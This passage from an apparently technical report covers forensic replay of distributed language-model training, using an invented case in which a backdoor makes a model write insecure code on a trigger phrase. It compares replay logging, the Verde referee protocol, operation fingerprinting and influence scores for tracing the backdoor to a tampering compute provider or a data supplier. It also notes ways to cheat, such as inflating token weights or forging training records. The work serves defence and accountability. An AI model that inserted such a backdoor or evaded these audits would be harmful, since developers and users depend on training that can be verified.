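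To make such a run replayable, the team records what it calls an event tape. At every step, each worker logs its own progress and the latest step it knows of for every other worker. This list of counters, called a vector clock, shows which messages had reached the worker by then. The tape also holds token counts, failures and recoveries. During a replay, the workers follow the tape instead of reacting to real delays, and the team reports that this reproduces the weights bit for bit. In the invented case, with eight learners, a server and a generous 500 bytes per worker per step, the tape would be less than 100 MB.

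The tape doesn't remove differences between processors. One experiment used two generations of Google's TPU chips, so an exact replay would need either the same kind of chip for each learner as in the original run or arithmetic that gives the same results on any hardware.

Checkpoints also need to be coordinated, because the workers are never all at the same step. If the server saved its state just after receiving an update, and the learner saved its state just before sending it, a resumed run could apply the update twice. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the server saves its own state first, and its next message tells each learner to save its state too. The server also saves any messages that learners sent before they received this instruction, so that a replay can deliver them again.

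A learner that returns after a long absence copies its weights and optimizer values from a healthy learner. If provider 3 had tampered with its training state and provider 5 copied it, provider 5's later updates could carry the harm, and an investigator could wrongly blame provider 5. The log should therefore record which learner copied from which.

The team also writes artificial tapes to test how training copes with failures. An investigator could use the same technique to keep all the data and change only the timing. If the backdoor appeared under every tape they tried, they could largely rule out an accident of timing as its cause.

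### Text from an earlier version of the model

Reinforcement learning now often runs asynchronously because rollouts, the responses and actions that the model generates for training, vary widely in length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly one training step in five used at least one rollout that took more than six hours. The generating engine received new weights after every step and continued its unfinished rollouts with them, so a single rollout could come from several versions of the model. On average, the tokens used for training came from a model five versions earlier.

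Reflection records the version of the weights that generated each token, the candidate tokens the engine could choose from, and the experts it used. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, describes tagging each rollout with a single version, even though the weights can change while the engine is generating it. That tag alone would not be enough for an exact replay, because it doesn't show where in the rollout the weights changed.

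Replay also depends on the engine's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier text so that the engine doesn't have to process that text again for every new token. When new weights arrive, the engine can keep the old cache or rebuild it, and this choice may change the next token's probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that keeps the old cache and deletes it once the rollout is complete. An investigator could reconstruct the deleted cache from each token's version number if the log also records that the engine kept the old cache when the weights changed.

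The developer can store the generated text or regenerate it later. Beam's training produced over 100 million rollouts. If each had 20,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the text would take up about 8 TB at four bytes per token. Storing the experts chosen for each token would take far more space. Eight experts in each of 49 layers, at one byte each, add 392 bytes per token, or 784 TB in all. With bit-exact arithmetic, an investigator could recompute these choices.

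To regenerate the text, the investigator needs the random seed and the right version of the weights, and may have to replay training to recover those weights. The engine must also be batch-invariant. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, achieve this by fixing the settings that determine which kernels the engine uses. They regenerated rollouts bit for bit with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Generation took 3% longer per token than with standard software, and a whole training step took up to 18% longer. This overhead is small enough to make regeneration a useful check on a provider who returns suspicious text. Web pages and other outside material that the model consulted would still have to come from the log.

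The log also needs the probability that the engine gave each token, because the training program uses it to correct for staleness:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability under the current weights}}{\text{probability when generated}}.$$

The larger $\rho$ is, the more the token counts. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the original probability because recomputing it later may give a different value. *GLM-5* (2026) also reuses the logged probabilities, and calls tracking the exact ones across several weight updates "computationally prohibitive". But a dishonest provider could report a fifth of the true probability and make a token count five times as much. Motif 3's training program restricts $\rho$ to between 0.2 and 5, which would limit this kind of cheating but not prevent it.

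Timing also affects which rollouts the model learns from. Reflection discards those that miss a deadline. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would favour short responses, since these are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek-AI therefore logs each token as soon as the model generates it, and resumes an interrupted rollout from the last logged token. The system in *RLBoost* (2025) can continue an interrupted rollout on another machine, so one rollout may have several compute providers, and the log should include them all.

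*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, in which outsiders' machines, called miners, generate rollouts and upload them in windows of about six minutes. The training program draws from the stored rollouts, favouring recent ones. Each draw depends on which uploads have arrived, so the developer has to log which rollouts the program used and which miner sent each one.

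### Fixing the order in advance

Developers can avoid some of this logging by making the order predictable. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) describes an early system that fixed the delay at 1,024 training examples because variable delays had made the results hard to reproduce. To maintain the fixed delay, a machine that got ahead had to wait.

In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to models that learn to play Atari games. They first showed that timing affected training in an existing system, IMPALA. The model's weights changed 12 or 13 times on average during 240 steps of play. When the researchers paused the training program for one second after each update, the weights changed only once, and the model learned at a noticeably different rate with the same settings. In Cleanba, the program that plays and the program that trains can get only one round apart.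 From the third round on, training always uses games played by the second-latest version of the model. This fixes which version produced the data, but the arithmetic must also be deterministic for the weights to match.

*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training within a batch, but updates the generating engine's weights only between batches. Every rollout therefore comes from a single, known version of the weights, though the engine still has to wait for the slowest rollout in each batch.

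*DORA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) avoids most of that waiting by keeping several versions of the model in use at once. Each rollout finishes under the version that started it, while new rollouts use the latest weights. Moving requests and weights between machines took about 4% of the running time on 64 GPUs and 3.6% on 128. On 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training, and 1.11 times as many as a system that switched versions partway through rollouts. The developer needs to log only one version number per rollout, but must also record which rollouts entered each batch, because training starts as soon as enough of them have finished.

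### If nobody logged the timing

An investigator can sometimes work out the order afterwards. Suppose the developer in the invented case kept each provider's sequence of microbatches and a hash of the training state after every update, but not the order of the updates. Starting from a checkpoint that includes the recent versions of the weights, the investigator can try each provider's next gradient, computed from each of up to 17 versions. That gives at most 136 combinations per update, and with bit-exact arithmetic the right one will reproduce the recorded hash. If none does, a provider may have tampered with its gradient, but the investigator can't tell which provider.

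With hashes only at the checkpoints, the search quickly becomes infeasible. Two updates allow up to 18,496 combinations, and the hypothetical case has 4,000 updates between checkpoints.

An investigator can answer some questions about contributors without knowing the order of updates. The manifest and the suppliers' signatures still show whose examples the developer sent to each provider, though not whether the server applied the resulting updates. If a provider signed hashes of the weights it received and the gradient it returned, an investigator who has those weights can check that gradient without replaying the rest of the run. Stored rollouts show who returned a harmful piece of text, but without the version number of the weights, it is hard to prove that the model, rather than the provider, wrote it.

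The investigator can also train several new models with supplier 17's examples and several without them, varying the timing each time. If the backdoor appears in every model trained with the examples and in none of the others, that is strong evidence that the examples can cause it. But the investigator couldn't reconstruct how it arose in the original run. A difference between the released model and a new one would no longer be evidence against any provider, because a change in timing could explain it just as well as a doctored gradient could.

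## Finding where the replay and the record first differ

If the developer trained synchronously or logged the timing, and also made the arithmetic bit-exact, the replay should reproduce the released model. If it doesn't, the investigator has to find the earliest step where the replay and the record differ. Every later step started from different weights, so their results will differ even if everyone involved was honest.

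### Fifteen comparisons for 20,000 steps

Suppose that in the invented case provider 3 began sending altered gradients at step 13,337. The developer kept a hash of the training state after every step, and the investigator has replayed the whole run and hashed each state too. The two sets of hashes match at the start and differ at the end. The investigator compares the hashes at step 10,000 and finds a match, so the difference must have arisen later. The hashes at step 15,000 differ, those at 12,500 match, those at 13,750 differ, and so on. Each comparison halves the stretch left to search, so the investigator needs at most

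$$\lceil \log_2 20{,}000 \rceil = 15$$

comparisons. The search ends with a match after step 13,336 and a mismatch after step 13,337.

This method could miss an earlier difference that had since disappeared. That is very unlikely, because each step spreads a difference to nearly all the weights. If the two states did become identical again, the earlier difference could not have affected the final model.

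Halving saves little time if the investigator already has both sets of hashes, because all 20,000 hashes take up only 640 KB. Someone replaying the run from the start can stop at the first mismatch. Halving also doesn't work when different people replay separate stretches, as Open-1B's volunteers would. Each volunteer starts from a recorded checkpoint, which already includes any earlier damage. A match between steps 15,000 and 15,500 therefore doesn't rule out a mismatch at step 13,337, so the volunteers have to check every stretch.

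Once the investigator has found the step, the hashes of the eight providers' gradients identify the provider. At step 13,337, seven of the hashes match those of the recomputed gradients, and provider 3's does not. At the next step all eight would differ, because the honest providers also worked from the altered weights. An investigator who checked only step 15,000 would therefore seem to have evidence against all eight providers.

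To check the later steps fairly, the investigator has to continue from the recorded state, including the alteration. A hash isn't enough to rebuild that state, so unless someone kept the altered gradient, the investigator has to resume from the next checkpoint, at step 13,500, and can't check the 163 steps in between.

### A referee who repeats one operation

Provider 3 might reply that the investigator's replay is wrong. Arun and colleagues designed the Verde protocol to settle such disputes. A client gives the same training job to two or more compute providers, called trainers. If their results differ, a referee that lacks the computing power to repeat the run decides which result to reject. Verde adapts a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013 for programs on ordinary processors.

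Verde first finds the step where the trainers diverged. Hashing the weights and optimizer values of a one-billion-parameter Llama model took about 2.5 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, which would add 14 hours to a run of 20,000 steps. The trainers therefore save only $N$ checkpoints and send the referee their hashes. The referee finds the first interval that ends in a mismatch, and both trainers rerun it, saving $N$ checkpoints within it. They repeat this until the interval is a single step. The share of the run that each trainer repeats is

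$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \cdots = \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

Halving corresponds to $N = 2$, and the trainers would repeat as many steps as there are in the whole run. With $N = 20$, trainers disputing a 20,000-step run would rerun 1,000 steps, then 50, then two or three, or about 5% of the run. They would need four rounds of messages instead of 15. For the invented model, each trainer would store 240 GB of checkpoints during the original run. With $N = 100$, they would repeat only about 1% of the run, but each would store 1.2 TB.

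The referee could now rerun the disputed step, but that would mean downloading a 12 GB checkpoint and having enough memory to train the model. Verde instead divides the step into operations, such as a matrix multiplication or an optimizer update. For each operation, the trainers record what it does, which other operations it connects to, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation for which the two records differ:

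| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The type of operation or its connections | Checks the model's definition |
| The hash of an input | Checks it against the starting checkpoint, or against the output of an earlier operation on which the trainers agree |
| The hash of an output | Recomputes the operation |

The trainers can't change their account partway through the dispute, because each hash they sent while searching for the step is the root of a Merkle tree that covers all of that step's operations.

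The referee needs to calculate something only if the disagreement is about an output. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The referee can split even the largest operation in most language models, attention's multiplication of queries and keys, into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. A cryptographic proof that the trainer did the work correctly would remove the need for a second trainer, but such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work itself. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes, so proving 20,000 steps would take 208 days.

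Verde at least doubles the computation needed for training, because two trainers must do the same job. It also relies on bit-exact arithmetic, such as RepOps provides, and on at least one trainer being honest. If all the trainers cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining false result. If they all report the same false result, the referee has no dispute to resolve.

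In the invented case, only provider 3 processed its microbatches during the run, so the investigator would have to act as the other trainer and recompute them, with an outside party as referee. If provider 3 refused to cooperate, the referee couldn't find the disputed operation. But anyone with the same inputs could still show that a gradient was wrong if provider 3 had signed its hash.

### Fingerprinting the operations

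Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, describe a similar search that the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses to debug its training runs. OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run, which might be a repeat of the same run or one that uses an older version of the software. It takes a fingerprint of the data entering and leaving operations such as attention and normalisation. It then finds the longest sequence of operations, counting from the start, for which all the fingerprints match. If $F_i$ and $F'_i$ are the fingerprints at operation $i$ in the two runs, the length of this sequence is

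$$p = \max\{k : F_i = F'_i \text{ for every } i \le k\}.$$

Engineers then look for the fault at operation $p+1$. Different software versions may combine operations or run them in a different order, so OpGuard first pairs operations of the same kind, on the same device, with data of the same shape, and leaves any others unmatched.

OpGuard computes a 32-bit fingerprint of an array by splitting it into 32-bit words and combining them with XOR, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of words have a 1 in that position. Changing any single bit therefore changes the fingerprint, but swapping two rows does not, and neither does flipping the same bits in two words. The fingerprint is good enough for finding accidental differences. However, a dishonest provider could choose changes that cancel out, so an investigation of tampering needs a cryptographic hash.

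The main example in the OpGuard paper is a training run on about a thousand GPUs, in which an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days changing settings without finding the cause. It was a timing error in a PyTorch kernel that had gone unfixed for seven years and occasionally corrupted a few numbers in the gradient of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The loss first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by 0.00001. The engineers estimated that diagnosis with OpGuard took 15 minutes, which includes reading and confirming its result but not replaying the run.

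An early version of OpGuard did not fingerprint that kernel, so it flagged the next operation that read the damaged weights, one training step later. With several compute providers, the same gap could shift the blame to the next provider whose work was checked, unless the log includes hashes of both what each provider received and what it returned.

By the time of publication, OpGuard had located the cause of 20 production faults, usually in minutes. Only two came from faulty hardware, and the rest were software errors or mismatched settings, including one in which machines added gradients in different orders. An investigator who finds a mismatch should therefore rule out ordinary bugs before suspecting tampering.

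Fingerprinting most operations makes training 25% to 45% slower, and fingerprinting all of them makes it 80% to 95% slower. A lighter mode that checks only data passing between machines slows training by about 1%, so ByteDance can leave it on. This mode found another 21 faulty machines that had all passed the manufacturers' health checks.

### Faulty chips that look like cheating

Those machines suffered from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. For several years, large developers have used exact replay to find such chips. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google built the training system for its PaLM language model so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bit-exact results. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the models that followed, describes using deterministic replay to isolate incorrect calculations. Google expected silent corruption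 to affect training every week or two.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster version. When a step's measurements look suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step and compares checksums from each device. Google replayed about 0.25% of steps this way and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those replays, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. The system usually identified a faulty chip within minutes, while in earlier runs this could take many hours.

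*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular operations and input values. The researchers therefore replay the original training job, giving two groups of GPUs the same data and comparing hashes where one set of layers passes its results to the next. This slows training by about 3%. They then search the suspicious group more closely for the defective GPU. By publication, the method had resolved 40 incidents.

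The replay has to stay close to the original job. Zhou and colleagues report a fault that appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay had left out the faulty machine. Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added it to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing.

Making training repeatable need not slow it much. Zheng and colleagues wrote deterministic versions of some kernels, then measured a difference of less than 0.01% in time per step between deterministic and ordinary training. DeepSeek-AI's experience was similar.

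Silent corruption gives provider 3 a possible defence. A mismatch would show that its gradient was wrong, but not that anyone altered it on purpose. An outside party could rerun the same microbatch on provider 3's GPU. If the same wrong gradient appeared, a hardware fault would be the likely explanation. A correct result would not rule out a fault, because some of the defective GPUs repeated their error in every replay and others in as few as one in 100 million.

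Repeated errors on similar examples wouldn't prove intent either, since real faults depend on the input. Examining the wrong gradients would be more informative, because a random fault is very unlikely to teach a model to write insecure code in response to one phrase. But this requires the full gradients, not just their hashes.

### When the numbers only nearly match

If the arithmetic isn't bit-exact, the hashes may differ from the first step, and halving no longer works. The investigator has to compare the numbers themselves and decide how large a difference to accept. Suppose $\theta_{t+1}$ is the recorded set of weights and $\theta'_{t+1}$ is the set the investigator computes from the recorded weights one step earlier. The investigator accepts the step if

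$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta'_{t+1} \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where the left-hand side is the distance between the two sets and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, honest rounding looks like cheating. If it is too large, a false record can pass.

There may be no good tolerance in between. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.0001 can be harmless in a model's output scores but serious in a number used to scale other values. They tested OpGuard without its controls on the order of arithmetic. With a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, it found the exact location of 10 of the 20 faults, and with $10^{-3}$ it found seven. TTrace, an earlier tool that relies on tolerances, detected 11 of the 20, but on average narrowed the cause only to a group of about 46 kernels. A mixture-of-experts model might need an even larger tolerance.

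Small differences can also add up over a long run. If each of 20,000 steps moved the weights by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the total shift would be $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$, even though every step would pass. Rounding errors in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving a shift of about $\sqrt{20{,}000}\,\varepsilon \approx 141\,\varepsilon$. These estimates ignore how training itself magnifies or shrinks differences. As an extra check, an investigator with the full gradients could add up the differences for each provider and see whether they consistently point in one direction.

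### Proof-of-learning and forged records

Before bit-exact replay was practical on different hardware, researchers proposed checks that rely on tolerances. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer gives a verifier checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier recomputes some of the intervals between checkpoints, usually those where the weights changed most, and accepts small differences. Proof-of-training-data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, tests whether each checkpoint has an unusually good fit to the examples it was supposedly just trained on. Both methods need much less computation than replaying a whole run, but Arun and colleagues note that neither offers a rigorous guarantee and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks. Donaghy and colleagues add that both could miss a backdoor created with only a few examples.

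Several groups then argued that a model's owner could forge the record by replacing some training examples with others that had almost the same effect on the weights. In the invented case, a developer might use a forged record to hide supplier 17's examples or to blame supplier 23. If that record passed the replay check, nobody could use replay to establish what data the model had learned from.

Later work found that forgery is harder than this suggested. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly recomputed training runs, on the same hardware and on different hardware, to measure the errors that arise without forgery. Existing forgery methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who based the tolerance on the errors measured without forgery would therefore catch most of these forgeries. However,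 the largest model tested had only 5.7 million parameters, and a better forgery method could leave smaller errors.

Baluta and colleagues argued for accepting no error, and proved that the existing methods could not produce an exact forgery. Suliman and colleagues reply that honest verifiers often lack the original hardware and can't avoid small differences. Hardware-independent arithmetic would remove that objection. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that finding a different, valid set of examples with exactly the same effect may be computationally infeasible, even for very simple models, but they have not proved this. For now, a bit-exact match is strong evidence that the run used the recorded examples, and stronger still if an outsider received the log's hashes during the run, before the backdoor came to light.

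### Why poisoned data passes

These comparisons can expose a provider who departed from the agreed calculation, but a match doesn't clear the suppliers. Verde has the same limit because the client supplies the training data. Two honest trainers who receive poisoned examples will produce the same poisoned model, and the referee will accept it.

The invented case has two versions. In one, the data are harmless and provider 3 inserts the backdoor by altering its gradients. In the other, every provider is honest and the backdoor comes from supplier 17's examples.

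| Check | Provider 3 altered its gradients | Supplier 17 sent poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the final training state | Differ | Match |
| Search for the first mismatch | Leads to step 13,337 | Finds nothing |
| Hashes of the providers' gradients at that step | Provider 3's differs | No such step |
| Referee | Rejects provider 3's result | Has no dispute to settle |
| Insecure code on trigger prompts from the replayed model | About 1% | 90% |

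When a provider has tampered with the run, a full replay also helps to show whether the tampering mattered. The investigator recomputes provider 3's gradients correctly, so the replay produces the model that the run would have produced without the alterations. If that model writes insecure code on only 1% of trigger prompts, the backdoor depended on the alterations. If the rate is still 90%, provider 3 broke the agreement, but the backdoor would have appeared anyway. This test requires continuing the replay past the mismatch to the end of the run.

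A provider could also replace the examples it received with poisoned ones. Its gradient would then differ from the recomputed one, and the investigator would correctly trace the mismatch to the provider rather than the supplier. But if supplier 17 delivered the poisoned examples, its signature and the hash of its delivery would match. Every provider would pass the comparison, and the investigator would have 64 suppliers to consider.

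## Shortlisting suspects with influence scores computed along the recorded run

The investigator can use influence scores to shorten the list of 64 suppliers before replaying the run with any of them left out. An influence score uses gradients to estimate how much one contribution changed a chosen behaviour. If the run is replayable, the investigator can compute scores for every training example at once, using a few times as much compute as training took.

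### Turning the behaviour into a number

The investigator can't differentiate the rate of insecure code on trigger prompts, because it comes from a count of answers, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count as it was. The simplest substitute is the loss on a fixed set of harmful completions. If $x_j$ is a trigger prompt and $y_j$ is an insecure answer that the model gave to it, then

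$$\phi(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)$$

is low when the model gives the insecure answers a high probability.

This number also falls for reasons that have nothing to do with security. A supplier of ordinary, well-written Python would lower it, because a model that has learned Python finds all Python code more probable. Subtracting the loss on secure answers to the same prompts removes much of this effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, use a method that needs no reference answers. The model answers each prompt ten times and a second model scores the answers. If $r_{jk}$ is the harmfulness of answer $k$ to prompt $j$, and $\bar r_j$ is the average for that prompt, the gradient is

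$$\nabla\phi \;\propto\; \sum_{j,k} (r_{jk} - \bar r_j)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_{jk} \mid x_j).$$

Features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

The choice of measurement can change who gets the blame. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) scored the same training data against eight arithmetic problems of the same type. The correlations between the rankings for different problems were only 0.075 to 0.418, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

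An artificial example of the behaviour can mislead the investigator. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then compared the gradient of that token with two targets. One target came from places where the model had written the token itself, and the other from putting the token at the start of a reply. The first target gave cosines of 0.11 to 0.30 across three training runs. The second gave cosines close to zero in two runs and −0.11 in the third, which is slightly the wrong direction. The investigator should therefore use insecure answers that the model actually produced.

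Using a single answer as the target is also risky, because the highest scores often go to training examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction $v$ in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. The direction corresponds to a trait, such as malice, and the method differentiates the strength of the activations along it, $\phi = v \cdot a(x)$. The resulting scores depend less on wording, but the investigator first has to find a direction that corresponds to writing insecure code.

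Whichever number the investigator picks, they should fix it before looking at the suppliers' names, and preferably repeat the analysis with a second one.

### Carrying the derivative back through every step

Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. In the recorded run every weight is 1, and setting $w_i$ to 0 removes the example while leaving its place in the batch. The final training state $s_T$ depends on these weights, so the chosen number does too. The influence score of example $i$ is the derivative

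$$I_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\, \phi\big(s_T(w)\big) \quad \text{at } w = (1, \dots, 1).$$

To compute it, write one training step as $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$, and let $\lambda_t$ be the derivative of the final number with respect to the state at step $t$. The chain rule gives

$$\lambda_T = \nabla\phi(s_T), \qquad \lambda_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad I_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lambda_{t+1}^{\top}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w_i}.$$

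The calculation works backwards from the finished model. At each step, $\lambda$ measures how much a small change in the state would alter the final number. Multiplying $\lambda$ by the change an example made to the state at that step gives the example's contribution. An example used more than once has a contribution for each use.

Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, which starts at 0. Example A moves it halfway towards 1, and example B then moves it halfway towards 2. The weight goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1.25. With weights $a$ and $b$ on the two examples,

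$$\theta_2 = 0.5a + b - 0.25ab.$$

At $a = b = 1$, the influence scores on the final value of $\theta$ are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. A moved the weight by 0.5, but the second step halved that effect. Subtracting A's score correctly predicts a final value of 1 without A, and subtracting B's correctly predicts 0.5 without B. Subtracting both scores predicts 0.25 without either example, but the weight would actually stay at 0. The scores do not account for the last term of the formula, in which the two examples interact.

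The derivative has to go through the optimizer that trained the model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods assumed the simplest optimizer even for models trained with AdamW. They compared influence scores with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one step. For GPT-2, at the highest learning rate tested, including AdamW's running averages in the formula raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73. Their method takes the data order, batches and learning rates from the training log, which a replayable run already has.

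### Regenerating the states with REPLAY

The backward calculation needs the training states in reverse order. In the invented case, storing all 20,000 of them at 12 GB each would take 240 TB. REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) present in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, saves only some of the states and regenerates the others by exact replay. The investigator could apply the idea to the 40 checkpoints from the original run:

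1. Load the checkpoint from step 19,500, replay the last 500 steps, and save every 25th state.
2. Start from the last of these, at step 19,975, replay the final 25 steps, and save every state.
3. Carry the derivative back through those 25 steps, add to the examples' scores, and delete the 25 states.
4. Do the same from step 19,950, then 19,925, and so on back to 19,500. Then move to the checkpoint at step 19,000.

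This requires about 85 saved states, or 1 TB, at any one time. Every step has to be replayed twice, in addition to the backward calculation.

REPLAY in general divides the run into $k$ stretches, divides each of those into $k$ shorter ones, and continues until a stretch has only $k$ steps. For a run of $T$ steps, the number of saved states grows in proportion to $k \log_k T$, and the algorithm runs the training $1 + \log_k T$ times. A larger $k$ uses more storage and less computing. For the invented run, ignoring constant factors:

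| $k$ | Saved states | Storage | Training runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 29 | 0.3 TB | 15 |
| 27 | 81 | 1.0 TB | 4 |
| 142 | 284 | 3.4 TB | 3 |

REPLAY depends on determinism. If a replay from step 19,975 produced states slightly different from those in the original run, the derivative would be computed partly from the wrong states, and the error would pass into the scores for all earlier steps. The investigator can check each regenerated state against the hashes from the original run.

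Determinism also lets a score describe the one model that was released, because when the starting weights, data order and arithmetic are fixed, only the weight given to each example can change the result. Without determinism, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) observe in *MAGIC*, the same data can produce different models, and some of the variation comes from chance and can't be attributed to any example. Earlier methods therefore estimated how models would change on average over many possible runs.

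Near-exact replay may be enough for a rough ranking. Deng and colleagues found that floating-point error and GPU nondeterminism were a small part of the total error in their scores. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which are more sensitive to rounding.

Exact replay doesn't guarantee useful derivatives. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training programs, the derivatives were often infinite. To be useful, they require the final model to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and in many training setups it doesn't. The researchers made an image classifier respond more smoothly by widening the network, scaling down its outputs and moving some of its layers, which slightly reduced its accuracy. A developer would have to make such changes before the recorded run. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest starting the calculation a few hundred steps into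 training, but then examples from before that point get no score.

### Predicting a removal

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses REPLAY to compute the scores and then adds them up. For any set $S$ of examples, it predicts that removal would change the number by

$$\Delta\phi(S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} I_i.$$

One backward pass covers all the examples, so the investigator can total the scores for each of the 64 suppliers, or for any pair of them. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that this takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A second behaviour would need another pass. In federated training the server never sees the clients' examples, so it could score only whole updates.

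To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of examples, retrained, and compared the predicted ranking of the retrained models with the actual one. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score, and a perfect score is 1. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Existing methods scored 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

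The largest test used a model with seven billion parameters. In *Bergson*, a paper on a software library that includes MAGIC, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of hazardous biology text. They used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test, removed the most influential 10%, and retrained. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after they removed a random 10%.

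Predictions get worse as the removed set grows, as in the example with A and B. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC's score for an image classifier fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. In the invented case, an average supplier provided only 1.6% of the data, but predictions may be worse for a supplier than for a random sample of that size. A supplier's examples resemble one another far more than randomly chosen examples do, so they are more likely to interact.

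The scores can also miss a shared cause. If suppliers 17 and 23 each sent enough poisoned examples to create the backdoor on its own, slightly reducing the weight of either supplier's examples would barely change the model's behaviour. Both suppliers would have scores near zero, so a low score isn't enough to rule a supplier out.

An investigator may want separate scores for hundreds of prompts, each of which would need its own backward pass. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can measure any weighted combination of prompts. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues use this to estimate the scores for every prompt from a limited number of combinations. In a test on a small language model with 500 test passages, their method was much less accurate with 100 backward passes than 500 separate passes were, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.995. An investigator who wants only the average behaviour over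 all trigger prompts needs just one pass, since an average is itself a weighted combination.

### Where long runs defeat the method

Most of the successful tests were on fine-tuning or small image classifiers. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues published a test on language models trained from scratch, with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training text came from the web, and the rest was synthetic arithmetic in four families: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal descriptions, and code. The target was the loss on two-step problems in an order the models had never seen in training.

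Over the full run of the smaller model, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined because the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step of the backward pass. Growth of 0.45% over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by about $10^{59}$, which causes overflow because the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass made every score finite but not accurate. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, and with only 12 retraining tests per seed, neither result was statistically distinguishable from chance.

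Short stretches worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the larger model, trained for 100 more steps from each, and scored only the data used in those steps. For each window, they removed 48 random sets of data and retrained:

| Problems solved at the start of the window, out of 200 | Agreement with retraining |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.86 |
| 89 | 0.99 |
| 174 | 0.99 |

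For the smaller model, agreement fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

According to Deng and colleagues, the scores treat each update as if it responded linearly to small changes in the data. The resulting error at each step grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the run. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the correlation between scores and measured effects fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.21 at 0.001. This would explain why the exact derivative of a long run can still poorly predict the effect of removing an example completely.

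The investigator could therefore test the 40 checkpoints on trigger prompts to find when the behaviour appeared. Suppose the rate of insecure code rose from 5% at step 12,000 to 60% at step 12,500. Five 100-step windows would cover the rise. But the scores for each window apply to the model at the end of that window, not the released model, and they leave out earlier data that may have helped make the rise possible.

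Lee and colleagues' windows differed from a recorded run in that they were new training on unseen data, with a constant learning rate and 512 text blocks per step instead of the original 64. On the smaller model, a window with 64 blocks per step scored only 0.08, although it also had more steps. An investigator working with the original steps should validate the scores in the same way, by removing random sets of data from a window and retraining. For one window, 48 such tests would take 4,800 steps, about a quarter of the original run.

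### Blaming a document or a supplier

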